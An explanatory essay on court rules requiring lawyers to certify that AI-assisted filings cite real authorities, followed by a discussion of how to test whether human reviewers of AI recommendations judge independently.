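Courts have received filings that cite cases invented by AI, and several now ask lawyers whether a filing is accurate instead of how it was produced. New York's Part 161, in force since 1 June 2026, doesn't require lawyers to disclose AI use, according to Mondaq's *New York’s Part 161*. Anyone who uses AI must check that the document contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Individual courts can adopt a model rule under which signing the document certifies this, and individual judges may still require disclosure.

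Florida's Supreme Court has overridden lower courts' orders that required statements about AI, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Of Florida Creates Statewide Standard For Artificial Intelligence Certification*. Since 15 June 2026, everyone who signs a court filing there has instead had to certify that its legal authorities exist and that the citations are accurate, as National Law Review's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (2026) explains.

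Connecticut courts also require filers to verify citations, authorities and evidence produced by AI, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that the 10th Circuit now requires human review of every filing that uses AI. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include separate guidelines on verifying AI-assisted work and on communication, disclosure and consent.

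A lawyer's certification that a case exists is much more useful to a judge than a statement about who found it. The judge can look the case up, and the lawyer doesn't need to remember how it got into the filing. That matters because, as Zindulka and colleagues point out, courts may ask lawyers months after a filing which parts of it AI generated. But accurate citations don't show whether AI shaped the argument. This may matter little for a lawyer, whose opponent will present the other side. It would matter more for an expert witness, who is supposed to give an independent opinion.

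### When a person signs off on a system's recommendation

A human reviewer's signature on an AI-assisted decision is often meant to show that the reviewer judged the case independently. It proves that the reviewer approved the decision, but not that they would have made it without the recommendation. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the recommendations changed the reviewer's decisions either, since the judge in Dane County made decisions that matched about 70% of the recommendations without seeing them.

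To check how independent its reviewers are, an employer could permanently hide a small share of the software's recommendations. If Marek assessed 2,000 claims a year and the software hid its recommendation for a random tenth of them, his employer could estimate the 13-point difference to within about 6 points. He would have to decide those 200 claims unaided, but his signature already implies that he can.
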